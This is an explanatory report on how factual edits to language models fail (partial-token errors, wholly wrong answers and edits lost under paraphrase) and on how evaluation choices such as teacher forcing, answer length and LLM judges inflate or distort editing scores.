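# How factual edits to language models fail: partly correct answers, wholly wrong answers and edits lost under paraphrase

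## What a factual edit is and what it means for one to fail

Factual editing, also called knowledge editing or model editing, changes what a language model answers about one fact without retraining the model. A language model learns facts from its training text, and some of them are wrong from the start or go out of date. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model trained in 2019 that might still favour Theresa May over Boris Johnson when asked who the British prime minister is. Retraining a large model to replace one name is far too expensive, so an edit is meant to change that one answer and leave everything else as it was. The change can be made in the model's weights (the numbers set by training), in a memory added to the model, or in the prompt.

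An edited model can get half of a name right, or it can answer one wording of a question with the new name and another with the old name. Many studies record only whether an edit worked, but anyone deciding whether to keep an edit needs to know which of these happened.

### Facts and tokens

Most work on editing writes a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. In an example from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), the Space Needle is the subject, its location in a city is the relation, and Seattle is the object. A prompt gives the subject and relation, and the model supplies the object. An edit changes only the object. *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023) writes this as (s, r, o → o*), where o* is the target, the answer the edited model is supposed to give. The old answer is whatever the model gave before the edit,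 true or not. The edited wording is the exact prompt used to make the edit, and a paraphrase is a differently worded prompt for the same fact.

The triple runs from subject to object. Asking which landmark Seattle is famous for reverses that direction, so it is not a paraphrase of asking where the Space Needle is. A question whose answer only follows from the edited fact is not a paraphrase either, such as asking which party the president belongs to after an edit changes who the president is. Researchers test such consequences separately and call this portability.

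A model reads and writes text as tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks, and it produces the object one token at a time. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in a fixed vocabulary. In the simplest way of generating an answer, the model adds the most probable token to the text, then computes the next one from the longer text. Because the vocabulary is finite, common words tend to have their own token, while a rarer name has to be built from several. A diagram in *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) shows the target "BC Jean and Toby Gad", the writers of the song "If I Were a Boy", as five tokens.

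A target of five tokens gives the model five places to go wrong, and they are not independent. A wrong first token becomes part of the text from which the second one follows. (Many editing tests remove this dependence through teacher forcing, which feeds the model the correct preceding tokens while scoring each next one.)

### One edit and three ways for it to fail

QAEdit, a test set built by Yang and colleagues, has an entry on the photographer Grete Stern. The question used in the edit is "To whom was Grete Stern married?", the target answer is "Horacio Coppola", and the paraphrase is "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?". The model's answers in this example are all invented. Suppose it answered "Ernst Weber" before the edit.

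After the edit, the model might answer "Horacio Weber". This is a partial-token error, meaning that the answer contains some of the target's tokens but does not state the target. The edit clearly had an effect, but the answer does not tell a reader whom Stern married.

Or the model might keep answering "Ernst Weber". This is a full factual failure, an answer that does not convey the target even in part. A new wrong name or a string of repeated syllables would also count. The category therefore includes both edits that had no visible effect and edits that broke the model's ability to answer at all.

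Finally, the edit is lost under paraphrase if the model answers "Horacio Coppola" to the edited wording but "Ernst Weber" to the paraphrase. A tester who tried only the edited wording would miss this failure.

Partial-token errors and full factual failures can be identified from a single answer, whereas identifying loss under paraphrase requires comparing the answers to the original prompt and its paraphrase. The labels can therefore overlap. For example, an edit lost under paraphrase may also produce a partial-token error, such as "Horacio Weber", in answer to the paraphrase. Some answers, such as "Coppola" alone, are hard to classify without a labelling rule. The three-way division is a working scheme, and published studies sort failures in several other ways that overlap with it.

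### How the methods make an edit

These models are transformers, which represent each token as a list of numbers, called its hidden state, and revise that list in a series of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Many editing methods change the feed-forward weights.

Fine-tuning continues ordinary training on the new fact alone. A version called FT-L trains only one layer and uses the prediction at a single position to raise the probability of every token in the target, though a model writes a name one token at a time. To correct this, *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) presents FT-M, which trains the same layer with the usual objective on the target's tokens.

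Learned editors use a second network, trained in advance on sample edits, to compute the weight changes. In MEND, developed by Mitchell and colleagues, this network takes the gradient that fine-tuning would use (the direction in which each weight should move to make the target more likely) and turns it into a more selective change. It is trained to produce changes that make the model answer a rewording of the edited question correctly while barely shifting its output for an unrelated input.

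Locate-then-edit methods first work out which weights matter for recalling a fact and then rewrite those.

- ROME, from Meng and colleagues, treats a feed-forward layer in the middle of the model as a lookup table. The key represents the subject, read off at the last token of its name, and ROME writes in a new value that makes the model predict the target. The relation enters only through the value.
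- MEMIT extends this to many facts at once. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, spread the change over several layers so that each carries a share of it.
- AlphaEdit adds a safeguard for other facts. It projects the weight change into the null space of the knowledge it is meant to preserve, which means that it keeps only those directions of change that leave the layer's output for that knowledge as it was.

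Added-memory methods leave the original weights unchanged. GRACE keeps a codebook of hidden states from edited prompts, each with a replacement, and swaps in the replacement when a new prompt matches an entry. WISE stores edited facts in a side memory, and a router sends each query to either the side memory or the main one. An edit can therefore affect the answer to a paraphrase only if the paraphrase matches a codebook entry in GRACE or is routed to the side memory in WISE.

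The last family of methods puts the new fact in the prompt. ICE places "Imagine that" and the fact before the question. IKE also adds worked demonstrations of three types, called copy, update and retain. It chooses them from a store for their similarity to the case at hand. Neither method changes the model's weights, so the edit lasts only while the fact is in the prompt.

### The test sets

ZsRE, short for zero-shot relation extraction, began as a question-answering collection. De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, were the first to test factual edits on it. Its paraphrases come from back-translation, which means translating a question into another language and back. This is easy to do, but Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, object that the results often differ from the original only in minor wording. A model can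 therefore pass the test without having answered a very differently worded question.

CounterFact is deliberately harder. Meng and colleagues filled its 21,919 records with false statements, such as that Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine, because a model may already assign a fairly high probability to a proposed correction, leaving little for the edit to change, whereas a falsehood starts with a low probability. Each record has two paraphrases and ten prompts about neighbouring subjects that share the old object. If the edit moves the Eiffel Tower out of Paris, the neighbours might include the Louvre, whose location should stay the same. A careless edit is more likely to alter facts about these neighbours than facts drawn at random.

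QAEdit is the closest of the three to ordinary use. Yang and colleagues took its 19,249 entries from the question-answering collections Natural Questions (queries people put to Google), TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The language model GPT-4 identified the subject of each question and wrote the paraphrase. Each entry also has an unrelated question from ZsRE, which in Grete Stern's case is "When was the clock tower built in London?". Yang and colleagues test a model only on the QAEdit questions it got wrong before the edit, so a correct answer afterwards is at least new.

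The paraphrase for Stern changes nearly every word of the question except her name. Yao and colleagues note that most rephrased prompts likewise reword the relation and keep the subject. They test aliases of the subject separately, as part of portability. Success on these paraphrases is therefore evidence that an edit survives rewording of the relation, but much weaker evidence that it survives other ways of referring to the subject.

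### Reliability, generalization and locality

Nearly every study uses the same three measures. Here, f is the model before the edit, f′ is the model after it, x is the edited wording and y is the target.

- **Reliability** is the share of edits for which f′(x) = y, the success rate on the edited wording.
- **Generalization** is the share of paraphrases x′ for which f′(x′) = y.
- **Locality** is the share of unrelated prompts z for which f′(z) = f(z).

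Yao and colleagues define locality by comparing the edited model's answers with the ones it gave before the edit, not with the correct answers. If the model gave the wrong year for the London clock tower before the Stern edit and gives the same wrong year afterwards, the edit still satisfies locality.

Papers differ more in the names they use than in the ideas behind them. Meng and colleagues call reliability "efficacy" and locality "specificity". De Cao and colleagues use "reliability" more broadly, to mean updating a fact without disturbing others, and call success on paraphrases "consistency". In *Editing the Mind of Giants*, Hsueh, Huang and colleagues (2024) use "generalization" to cover many kinds of related instances, including paraphrases. Readers should check what each paper counted before comparing the numbers.

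The test for a correct answer also varies. On CounterFact, Meng and colleagues count an edit as effective if the model now gives the target a higher probability than the true object. An edit can pass this test even when a third answer is more probable than both, in which case the model would write neither.

### Why one percentage hides the kind of failure

Suppose a study reports a success rate of 50 per cent. If it scored each answer as one or zero, "Horacio Weber" and "Ernst Weber" both scored zero, so the success rate doesn't distinguish an edit that partly worked from one that failed completely. Giving credit for each correct token doesn't solve this, because an average of 50 per cent could mean that every answer was half right, or that half the answers were right and the other half were wholly wrong.

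Pooling the prompts loses still more information, because the score no longer shows whether edits failed outright or only under paraphrase. Mitchell and colleagues define "edit success" as average accuracy over the edited wording and related wordings together, and Zhang and colleagues also merge the two under that name. They have good reason to, since an edit that changes only one phrasing has hardly changed the fact. Suppose, though, that 100 facts are edited and each is tested with the edited wording and one paraphrase. A model that answers every edited wording correctly and fails every paraphrase scores 50 per cent. So does a model that answers both prompts correctly for 50 of the facts and neither prompt for the other 50. The first model has lost every edit under paraphrase, while the second has lost none because its failed edits never worked on the edited wording.

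Reporting reliability and generalization side by side is better, but it still doesn't show how many edits were lost under paraphrase. If 100 edits, again with one paraphrase per fact, give 80 per cent reliability and 60 per cent generalization, then between 20 and 40 edits were lost. The number is 20 if every fact that passed on the paraphrase also passed on the edited wording. It is 40 if all 20 facts that failed on the edited wording passed on the paraphrase. Finding the exact number requires the individual answers, with each fact's answer to the edited wording paired with its answer to the paraphrase.

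## Collecting answers that show how the model really behaves

Pairing the answers in this way is worthwhile only if they are the answers that a user of the model would get. Many published scores rest on something else. The tester feeds the model the correct answer piece by piece and ignores whatever it would have written past the correct length. Collecting real answers takes five steps:

1. Ask the unedited model the question and confirm that it does not already give the target.
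2. Apply the edit.
3. Generate freely, so that each new token follows from the model's own previous tokens.
4. Let the output run to a natural end.
5. Keep all of it, including whatever comes after the answer.

### The answer before the edit

An edit should not be credited with an answer that the model already gave, but common test sets include questions that models can answer before editing. *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama2-7B, before any editing, scored 47.40 per cent on a set of recent Wikidata facts, 37.49 per cent on ZsRE and 61.35 per cent on WikiBio, a set of biographies. After editing with FT-L, its WikiBio score was 66.70 per cent, a gain of only about five points.

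Huang and colleagues built a test set, HalluEditBench, that contains only questions the model under test has answered wrongly. They collected 143,557 triples from the public database Wikidata and dropped those whose subject and relation had more than one object, because questions about them would have no single correct answer. Canada, for example, has diplomatic relations with both India and Greece. They used rules to turn the remaining triples into questions and compared each model's answers with the recorded objects. Different models get different facts wrong, so each model needs its own list. They found 12,619 errors for Llama2-7B, 13,210 for Llama3-8B and 14,366 for Mistral-v0.3-7B, and sampled about 2,000 per model.

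The test after the edit reuses the question from the check, so every method starts from a score of zero. FT-M, which scored close to 100 per cent on the older sets, corrected only about 60 per cent of the errors in Llama2-7B and Mistral-v0.3-7B. MEMIT's score dropped similarly.

Paraphrased questions should also be tested before the edit. Huang and colleagues found that unedited models that had failed every question in its original form still answered some rewordings correctly. A correct answer to a paraphrase after the edit may therefore be one the model could already give. Comparing answers from before and after the edit can also reveal damage. After GRACE edits, accuracy on reworded questions was clearly lower than in the unedited models.

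The check should use the same prompt format and settings as the later test. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, assembled 1,000 ZsRE questions for which the answer that Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave from memory differed from the target. Yet the unedited model got 18.10 per cent of them right when scored by exact match, which requires the whole answer to equal the target. It got 34.00 per cent right when scored by a judge, a second language model that decides whether an answer is correct. Most likely, the selection and the scoring prompted the model differently, so it could get a question wrong in one format and right in the other.

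With CounterFact's false targets, the old answer only has to differ from the target.

If filtering is impractical, a study should at least report the unedited model's score alongside the edited model's. *EtCon* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this for a run of 1,000 successive edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On QAEdit, the model scored 12.7 per cent before editing, 15.4 per cent after editing with GRACE and 8.1 per cent after editing with WISE. GRACE had therefore achieved very little, and WISE had left the model worse off on the questions it was meant to fix.

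The tester should also save the model's answer to each question before the edit. Otherwise, nobody can later tell whether a wrong answer is the old one or a new error.

The main thing to record when applying an edit is how many edits that copy of the model has already received. In their main experiment, Yang and colleagues apply each edit to a fresh copy of the original model, whereas Li and colleagues apply one edit after another to the same copy. Results from the two designs are not comparable because later edits can destroy earlier ones. When Yang and colleagues tested 1,000 edits in a row, most methods ended up close to useless.

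### Teacher forcing, token by token

A model in use has only the question and its own words to go on. Let x be the question, y₁ to y_L the tokens of the target, and t₁, t₂ and so on the tokens that the model predicts. Taking the most probable token each time, the two ways of testing differ only in the text on which each prediction depends:

- **Free generation:** tⱼ is the token v with the highest P(v | x, t₁, …, tⱼ₋₁).
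- **Teacher forcing:** tⱼ is the token v with the highest P(v | x, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁).

*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains that in teacher forcing, the tester appends the correct answer to the question, runs the model once over the combined text and reads its prediction at every position. This is faster than free generation, where the tester has to run the model again for every token it adds.

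Yang and colleagues illustrate the trouble with the question of who wrote "If I Were a Boy", a song that Beyoncé recorded:

| Position | Part of the answer supplied | Model's prediction | Target's token | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | Beyoncé | BC | no |
| 2 | BC | Jean | Jean | yes |
| 3 | BC Jean | is | and | no |
| 4 | BC Jean and | Toby | Toby | yes |
| 5 | BC Jean and Toby | Gad | Gad | yes |

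The model gets the first token wrong, but the tester replaces "Beyoncé" with the correct token, "BC", before the model predicts the second. By the last position, the model has been given the whole answer except a surname. It scores 3 out of 5. Without these replacements, the same model generates "Beyoncé is the writer" and stops.

Teacher forcing also misclassifies the failure, which is a bigger problem than an inflated score for anyone sorting failures by type. When the model answers freely, it writes no part of the target and never produces "Jean", "Toby" or "Gad", so the answer is a full factual failure. Teacher forcing makes it look like a partial-token error, as though the edit had half worked.

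Supplying the correct tokens cannot turn a wrong answer into one that is right at every position, though. If every prediction under teacher forcing is correct, free generation must begin with the whole target, because the model has the same text before it at each position in both cases. Supplying the correct tokens can therefore raise a score only by giving credit for tokens after a mistake. Teacher forcing also helps the model by ending the answer at the right place, since the tester reads exactly as many predictions as the target has tokens.

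The practice was nearly universal. *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (He, Song and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the original experiments behind twelve editing methods and found free generation in only one, ICE. Yang and colleagues trace the practice to the code released with ROME and IKE, which later researchers reused. They list HalluEditBench among the works that inherited it, so even FT-M's 60 per cent there may be too high. EasyEdit, a widely used editing toolkit, now supports both ways of testing.

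### How far the scores fall

To measure the effect, Yang and colleagues tested six methods (FT-M, MEND, ROME, MEMIT, GRACE and WISE) on three models (Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b) with three test sets. MEND is incompatible with Llama-3-8b, which leaves 17 pairings of method and model. They scored each pairing under two protocols:

- **The older protocol** gives the model the bare question, uses teacher forcing, ends the answer at the target's length and scores it by match ratio, the share of the target's positions at which the model's token is correct.
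- **The realistic protocol**, which they call WILD, puts a short instruction before the question, generates freely and stops at a full stop, a line break or the end-of-text marker. GPT-4o-mini then judges the answer correct or incorrect.

These are the averages over all 17 pairings:

| Test set | Reliability, older | Reliability, realistic | Generalization, older | Generalization, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
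| ZsRE | 0.956 | 0.438 | 0.792 | 0.400 |
| CounterFact | 0.965 | 0.557 | 0.405 | 0.283 |
| QAEdit | 0.956 | 0.389 | 0.779 | 0.351 |

Average reliability on QAEdit falls from 0.956 under the older protocol to 0.389 under the realistic one. Most of the drop comes from the change in protocol, since scores on the two established test sets also fall steeply. QAEdit is a little harder than those sets under the realistic protocol, but under the older one its average equals that of ZsRE to three decimal places.

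The ranking of the methods also changes. On QAEdit with Llama-3-8b, GRACE scores slightly higher than ROME under the older protocol (0.999 versus 0.987) but far lower under the realistic one (0.018 versus 0.691).

Scores rise rather than fall under the realistic protocol in five of the 102 comparisons, all on CounterFact paraphrases. ROME and MEMIT score higher on both Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b, and FT-M scores higher on Llama-3-8b. The largest rise is ROME's on Llama-3-8b, from 0.422 to 0.491. This is probably because many CounterFact targets are a single word, such as "medicine". With a one-token target, the tester has no earlier part of the answer to give away. The older protocol also gives no credit for a correct word in the wrong place, so a model that replies "the field of medicine" fails at the only position checked, while a judge would accept the answer.

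Later work has found similar gaps in newer methods. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (Jung, Son and Lim, 2026) tests AlphaEdit after a long sequence of edits from MQuAKE, a test set built for questions that combine several facts. AlphaEdit's reliability falls from 0.912 under teacher forcing to 0.604 under free generation on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and from 0.986 to 0.201 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

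On paraphrases, its scores rise slightly in both models, to 0.514 and 0.389. On Qwen, the edited model does better with the paraphrase than with the wording used to make the edit. The edited wordings in this study are sentences to complete and the paraphrases are questions, and a model trained to follow instructions may be better at answering questions than at completing sentences. Teacher forcing hides the paraphrase's advantage, because on that measure the edited wording scores 0.986 and the paraphrase only 0.369.

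### Where the answer ends

The two protocols differ in four ways, so we cannot tell from the fall to 0.389 how much each difference contributes. Yang and colleagues therefore tested Llama-3-8b on 3,000 random QAEdit questions, changing one setting at a time. The results below are for questions given without an instruction. Both decoding tests stop at the target's length and score answers by match ratio. Both stopping tests use free generation and have a judge score the answers.

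| Method | Teacher forcing | Free generation | Stop at target's length | Natural stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.202 |
| ROME | 0.985 | 0.967 | 0.954 | 0.478 |
| MEMIT | 0.965 | 0.929 | 0.886 | 0.461 |
| GRACE | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.301 |
| WISE | 0.908 | 0.765 | 0.700 | 0.046 |

Changing the decoding barely lowers most methods' scores here. FT-M's score doesn't drop at all, as expected, since it already had every token right. WISE makes more mistakes to begin with, and under free generation each mistake can lead to others. Natural stopping, however, cuts ROME's score by half and FT-M's by four fifths, although the models produce the same opening words as before.

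Yang and colleagues call teacher forcing the most severe fault of the older protocol, and they count the leaked length as part of it. Their experiment suggests that the leaked length is by far the larger part of the fault when the prompt is a bare question. In that case, free generation doesn't lower FT-M's score, while natural stopping lowers it by 80 points. When the prompt includes an instruction, the drops are 14 and 22 points respectively. Correcting one setting doesn't correct the other, so a tester has to correct both.

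Some recent work has corrected only one of these problems. *HoReN* (2026), a paper on large-scale sequential editing, has the model generate every token from its own previous ones, so it no longer sees the correct answer. But the paper fixes the number of tokens at the length of the target, then scores by match ratio. The model therefore never has to end the answer itself, which is where most of the failures in the experiment above occurred.

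A full stop is a reasonable place to stop generating a short factual answer, but it would cut "J. K. Rowling" down to "J". A line break or the end-of-text marker is safer for names with initials. Some edited models never produce any of these, so the run also needs a maximum length well above that of any plausible answer.

### Failed edit or failure to stop?

When Yang and colleagues looked at what the edited models had written beyond the target's length, they found three kinds of surplus text.

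- **Repetition.** Asked who got the first Nobel Prize in physics, a model wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" again and again.
- **Irrelevance.** Asked for the first woman nominated to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of India's parliament, a model began with the target, "Mary Kom", and turned it into a sentence about the first woman boxer to qualify for the Olympics.
- **Contradiction or error.** Asked "When does April Fools' Day end at noon?", with "April 1st" as the target, a model wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd".

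All three outputs begin with the complete target, so a tester who stopped at the target's length would mark them all correct, but they are not equally bad. The first is tedious to read but still tells the reader who won the prize. The third gives two dates and no way to choose between them. It seems fair to call the Röntgen output a failure to stop and the April output a failed answer, regardless of how the edit changed the model's weights.

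The cause of the surplus is harder to identify. A model trained only to continue text, such as Mistral-7b, may keep writing after a bare question even without an edit. This can be tested by giving the unedited model questions it answers correctly, applying the same stopping rule and counting how often it continues. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the edit must cause at least part of the surplus, because FT-M and ROME started from the same model and questions, scored 1.000 and 0.954 at the target's length, and then fell to very different levels. FT-M's training doesn't teach the model to stop unless the target tokens include an end marker.

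Surplus text does not explain every low score. Yang and colleagues attribute the near-total failure of GRACE and WISE mainly to wrong information that follows a correct answer. This fits WISE, which in their stopping test with an instruction scores 0.482 when the output stops at the target's length and 0.108 when it stops naturally. It does not fit GRACE, which scores 0.003 in that test even at the target's length, because its edited model almost never produces the target when given the instruction.

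Li and colleagues argue more generally that the edit changes the weights, but the change does not carry through into what the model writes. Teacher forcing is a problem in the edit as well as the test, because most editing methods train the model to predict each token of the target with the correct tokens before it. In use, the model has to continue from its own text, which may already contain errors.

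Edit-then-Consolidate adds a second round of training after the edit. For each edited question, the model writes eight complete answers. A set of rules gives each answer a reward, and the training makes answers that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Seventy per cent of the reward is for a final answer that matches the target. Smaller shares are for following the required format, leaving out extraneous text and avoiding self-contradiction.

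On ZsRE with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this second round raised FT-M's reliability from 16.6 to 62.9 per cent and AlphaEdit's from 18.7 to 50.4. It raised the unedited model's reliability only from 2.8 to 5.2 per cent. Li and colleagues conclude that the edits had put something into the weights that the extra training then brought out.

That is probably right, though the comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. If none of the eight answers contains the target, all eight get the same score for accuracy, and the training has no better answer to reinforce. An unedited model that almost never names the target can therefore hardly improve. The result does show that the edited models produced the target at least occasionally, even where the scored answer was wrong. On CounterFact, Li and colleagues' own editing step scored 3.3 per cent by itself and 67.1 per cent after the second round. A tester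 who saw only the first figure would have concluded that nearly all of those edits had done nothing.

The second round of training does not always help. Successive AlphaEdit edits had reduced Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on QAEdit to 0.0 per cent, and it stayed there after the extra training.

Li and colleagues also tested the effect of removing parts of the reward. Without the part for leaving out extraneous text, reliability on CounterFact fell from 67.1 to 56.1 per cent and generalization from 53.4 to 22.4. Without the part for consistency, reliability fell to 51.6. In one example, the target is the false claim that the football manager Fernando Santos is a citizen of the United States. A model trained without the reward for leaving out extraneous text answered "United States of America, Portugal". A model trained without the consistency reward gave the target, then corrected it by saying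 that Santos is Portuguese. In both outputs the surplus text is the old answer, and cutting it off would have removed the only visible sign that the old fact still influenced the model's output.

This is the best argument for judging the whole output, up to the model's stop token, as Li and colleagues do. Their judge must identify a single final answer and reject any response that contains several answers or a retraction.

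Gu and colleagues object that long outputs make judges unreliable. Targets in most editing test sets have fewer than five tokens, while outputs can run to 512, and they argue that this mismatch biases the judge. The problem may be visible in their results for RLEdit, a recent method that treats editing as reinforcement learning. They report 93.60 per cent under teacher forcing, 72.50 by exact match under free generation and 58.90 from the judge. A competent judge should accept any answer that exactly matches the target, so the judge's score should be at least as high as the exact-match score. Either the judge made many mistakes or it was reading text that the exact-match score left out. For AlphaEdit, the judge's score is higher, as expected, at 84.40 compared with 78.00 by exact match.

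The objection is a reason to check the judge, for example by reading a sample of its verdicts, rather than to go back to cutting answers at the target's length. If the tester stores the full text and marks where the target ends, anyone can score the opening words and the whole output separately and examine the cases where the two scores differ. The tester should also record what ended each output. If the output hit the maximum length, the model had not finished, and where the text stops depends only on the limit.

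## Sorting the answers into kinds of failure

The tester labels each answer after saving the full outputs. Loss under paraphrase can't be one of these labels, because identifying it requires comparing two answers.

Labelling therefore takes two steps:

1. Label the answer to the edited wording as correct, partial or wrong.
2. Label the answer to each paraphrase in the same way, without looking at the first label.

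Here "partial" means a partial-token error and "wrong" means a full factual failure. An edit is lost under paraphrase when the model answers the edited wording correctly but gives a partial or wrong answer to the paraphrase. The reverse also occurs, with the model failing on the edited wording but succeeding on the paraphrase. AlphaEdit's results on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct must include such cases, because paraphrases scored higher than the edited wordings.

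With several paraphrases per fact, the tester should keep every label and report how many paraphrases each fact had, because that number affects how many edits count as lost. Suppose that each paraphrase has a 20 per cent chance of failing, independently of the others, and that an edit counts as lost if any paraphrase fails. For the same model, 20 per cent of the working edits would count as lost with one paraphrase per fact, and 67 per cent (1 − 0.8⁵) with five.

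### An early scheme with four types

Zhang and colleagues made an early explicit attempt to sort editing errors. They edited Llama2-7b-chat with a range of methods and divided the errors on ZsRE into four types, which correspond only roughly to the labels used here:

| Type | What the model produces | Label here |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningless tokens | Line breaks or repeated letter combinations | Wrong, unless the complete target comes first |
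| Missing tokens | Only some of the target, without critical tokens | Partial, unless the rest still identifies the target |
| Knowledge-irrelevant text | Text unrelated to the expected fact | Wrong |
| Partial replacement | Other tokens in place of key tokens of the target, often fragments of the old answer | Partial, if any of the target survives |

Partial replacement was the main type of error overall. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to a conflict between the model's original knowledge and the target. But irrelevant text made up 47.3 per cent of FT-L's errors. SERAC, which uses a separate, smaller model to answer questions about edited facts, tended to produce meaningless tokens, probably because the smaller model is worse at generating text. AdaLoRA, which trains a small number of added weights, sometimes left out part of the target.

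All of these figures are shares of a method's errors, and the number of errors varies widely, so the shares for a method that rarely fails are based on very few answers. FT-L's success rate on ZsRE was only 53.93 per cent, which left many errors to classify. AdaLoRA's was 100.00 per cent, which should have left none. Zhang and colleagues revised their scores after improving the AdaLoRA code, so the error counts may come from an earlier run.

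The scheme also has no obvious category for an answer that is fluent, on topic and false. In one of the paper's examples, the edit changes the material of the Queen Amina Statue from bronze to limestone, but the model edited with AdaLoRA still answers "bronze", which is the most basic way for an edit to fail. That answer is not meaningless or a fragment of the target, and it is hardly irrelevant to the question. It could count as a replacement, but not a partial one, since it keeps nothing of "limestone". A new false answer, such as "marble", would be just as hard to classify.

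The counts also don't separate errors on the edited wording from errors on paraphrases, so a reader can't tell from them how often edits were lost under paraphrase.

### Rules for borderline answers

Most answers are easy to label, but the difficult ones need rules written before the tester sees the results. Suppose a model attributes the novel *Pudd'nhead Wilson* to Bret Harte, and an edit is meant to make it answer "Mark Twain". The outputs below are invented.

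| Output | Label | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| "Samuel Clemens" | Correct | An alias of the target counts as the target. |
| "Twain" | Correct | A short form counts if people use it for the target and the question rules out anyone else. |
| "Mark Harte" | Partial | A piece of the target joined to something else does not state the target. |
| "Shania Twain" | Wrong | The full name of someone else is a different answer, even if it shares a token. |
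| "Mark Twain, Bret Harte" | Partial | The target beside a rival, with no choice between them, conveys only part of what the reader needs. |
| "Mark Twain. No, it was Bret Harte." | Wrong | If the model corrects itself, the answer it settles on counts. |
| "I don't know who wrote it." | Wrong | A refusal does not convey the target. |
| "It was probably Mark Twain." | Correct | A hedge does not change which answer the model gives. |

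Counting the tokens an answer shares with the target would not produce these labels. If the target is "Mark Twain" and each first name or surname is one token, "Samuel Clemens" is correct but shares no tokens with the target, while "Shania Twain" is wrong but shares one of the two.

Under the rule for short forms, "Coppola" is a correct answer to who Grete Stern's husband was, because people call him by his surname and no other Coppola fits the question. "Brontë" is only partly correct as an answer to who wrote *Jane Eyre*, because three sisters of that name wrote novels.

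The label for "Shania Twain" is the most debatable. The answer fits better under wholly wrong answers than partial-token errors, even though it contains one of the target's tokens, because it is a complete and different answer, and a reader who believed it would be no closer to the truth. The same applies to an old answer that resembles the target. If an edit is meant to replace George H. W. Bush with George W. Bush and the model still outputs the father's name, the edit has failed completely, although nearly all the tokens match. The shared token in "Shania Twain" is still worth noting, because the edit may have made "Twain" more likely and the model may then have completed the wrong familiar name.

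Researchers have also had to decide how to score outputs that contain both the target and the old answer. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) uses the strictest rule. It counts an edit as successful only if the output, of up to 50 tokens, includes the target and omits the old answer, because an edited model may begin with the target and then revert. This rule rejects both mixed outputs in the table, but it would also reject "Mark Twain, not Bret Harte", which is a good answer.

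*Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer scale, with a judge scoring answers from 0 to 5 on questions that combine the edited fact with another one. An answer that mentions the new fact but also relies on the old one gets a 3. In one example, the model states the edited fact, withdraws it and answers from its original knowledge, and the judge gives it a 0. These two scores match the labels "partial" and "wrong" above. By the same logic, "Bret Harte. No, it was Mark Twain" is correct, though Li and colleagues' judge would reject it because it rejects any retraction.

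In the study by Yang and colleagues, the judge is instructed to grade each answer as either "correct" or "incorrect". The instructions give the example of a question about Barack Obama's children, with "Malia and Sasha" as the target answer. They count "Malia" alone as incorrect, along with "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" and the two correct names repeated several times. Under this report's rules, the first two outputs are partial, and the repeated answer is correct with a note that the model failed to stop. The low scores under the study's realistic protocol therefore combine at least three problems: false answers, incomplete answers and correct answers that went on too long.

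Each wrong answer needs a second label recording whether it is the old answer, another answer, a refusal or nonsense. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) describes an edit that changed "Paris" to "Philadelphia". After further training on other material, the model answered "London". If that answer had been recorded only as wrong, a reader might have assumed that the model had gone back to "Paris".

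### Exact match, substring search, judges and people

Four common ways of applying such rules are exact match, substring search for the target anywhere in the output, a language model acting as judge, and human labelling. With "Mark Twain" as the only reference answer, exact match accepts none of the eight outputs above, although three are correct. Substring search accepts the hedged answer, but it also accepts the two outputs that contain both names and misses "Samuel Clemens" and "Twain". Requiring the old answer to be absent removes the two false acceptances but not the two omissions. Accepting aliases, which Wikidata lists for its entities, would fix the omissions. None of these string tests can separate partial answers from wrong ones.

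Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, measured how closely automatic grading methods agree with people. They collected answers from nine models to 400 TriviaQA questions, then labelled each answer correct or incorrect using eleven language models, exact match and substring search. On a sample of 1,200 answers, three human judges agreed with their majority verdict 98.5 per cent of the time on average.

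Raw agreement can be flattering when one label is much more common than the other. If two labellers each call 90 per cent of answers correct at random, they will still agree on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82 per cent, of them. Scott's π corrects for this:

π = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. In the example, an observed agreement of 91 per cent would give a π of only 0.5.

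On this measure, multiplied by 100, the human judges scored 96. The three best language-model judges, Llama-3 70B, Llama-3.1 70B and GPT-4 Turbo, scored in the high 80s. Substring search scored 64 and exact match about 32. Substring search is not good enough for labelling individual answers, but it ranked the nine models almost exactly as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.99. It may therefore be good enough for deciding which of two editing methods is better, as long as it makes similar mistakes on both.

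The more worrying result for sorting failures is that GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-3 70B, when used as judges, tended to pass partial answers as correct. Thakur and colleagues hand-labelled the errors in 900 outputs from one model and checked how many of each kind the judges caught. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98.3 per cent of answers that named a wrong entity, and Llama-3 70B rejected 96.6 per cent. For answers that gave only part of the required information, the figures were 33.9 and 23.3 per cent.

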